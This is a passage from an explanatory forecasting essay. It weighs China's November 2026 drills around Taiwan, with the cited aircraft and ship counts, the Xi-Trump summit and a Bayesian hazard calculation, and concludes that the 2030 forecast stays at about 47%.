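China's naval drills in early November 2026 are a good test of this procedure because they were alarming and their meaning was disputed. AsiaOne's *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say* (2026), a Reuters report, cites a senior Taiwanese security official who said China had gathered more than 100 naval and coast guard vessels in the region. Their exercises included simulated attacks on Taiwanese cities. The official said the deployment was larger than Justice Mission 2025, China's last named exercise aimed at Taiwan, and that its scale suggested a rehearsal for a blockade and for wider operations in the Pacific. China said its aircraft carrier's part in the activity was routine.

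The drills are evidence about how likely a conflict is. They did not change how many chips Taiwan makes or how quickly other countries could replace them, so the delay stays at three years. A forecaster might even shorten it if the drills convinced them that China now favoured a blockade over an invasion, because a conflict would then be less likely to destroy the factories.

How far to raise the hazard depends on how surprising the drills were. A foreign intelligence source told Reuters that China normally holds exercises late in the year, when the weather is calmer, so large drills were likely even if China had no plan to attack. It was unusual for China not to announce them, but the source thought China wanted to apply pressure without a diplomatic backlash, which it could want without intending to fight.

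Aircraft counts put the drills in proportion. Taiwan's defence ministry recorded 294 Chinese military flights around the island in November 2026, according to *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026). This was the highest monthly total of 2026, and the 49 aircraft on 2 November were the most on any day of the year. But the monthly total was 27% lower than in November 2025 and 30% lower than in November 2024, so a headline about a record for the year would be accurate but misleading about the longer trend.

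The naval figures were more worrying. Connell reports that the ministry detected an average of 7.7 Chinese navy ships a day near Taiwan, also the highest monthly average of 2026. That count covers a smaller area than the official's figure of 100 vessels, so the two do not conflict. But sightings of other Chinese government ships, which would matter more in a quarantine, fell from 165 in October to 79.

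Tension also eased as the month went on. By 13 November, about 70 vessels remained inside the first island chain, the islands running from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. On 12 November, Xi Jinping gave a speech that urged peaceful unification and did not mention force. In the week around the Shenzhen summit, Chinese aircraft near Taiwan averaged only four a day, and Taiwan detected none on 28 November, when it held local elections.

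At the summit, the two governments agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). This is weak evidence of lower risk, because they have not said what the plan will contain or when it will be ready. The Straits Times reports a more practical step, the first meeting of a new US-China trade board on 13 November. But regular trade meetings may not affect either country's military plans for Taiwan.

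A forecaster can turn this into a number by starting from the earlier assumption that hazards of 1% and 5% a year are equally likely, which averages 3%. Large drills this autumn might have had a 90% chance if the true hazard were 5%, and a 75% chance if it were 1%. Seeing the drills raises the probability of the higher hazard from 50% to 55%, and the average hazard to 3.2% a year. If the calmer second half of the month was slightly more likely under the lower hazard, by a ratio of ten to nine, the average falls to 3.1%.

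The 2030 forecast then changes by less than a tenth of a percentage point and still rounds to 47%. The likelihoods are guesses, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them much. Even if the drills had been twice as likely under the higher hazard, the average hazard would have risen only to 3.7% a year and the forecast would have fallen by about half a percentage point.

A forecaster who cut the forecast from 47% to 42% because of the headlines would have been assuming a 10% risk of war every year. Chinese inspections of cargo ships bound for Taiwan might justify a cut that large, but another autumn military exercise does not.
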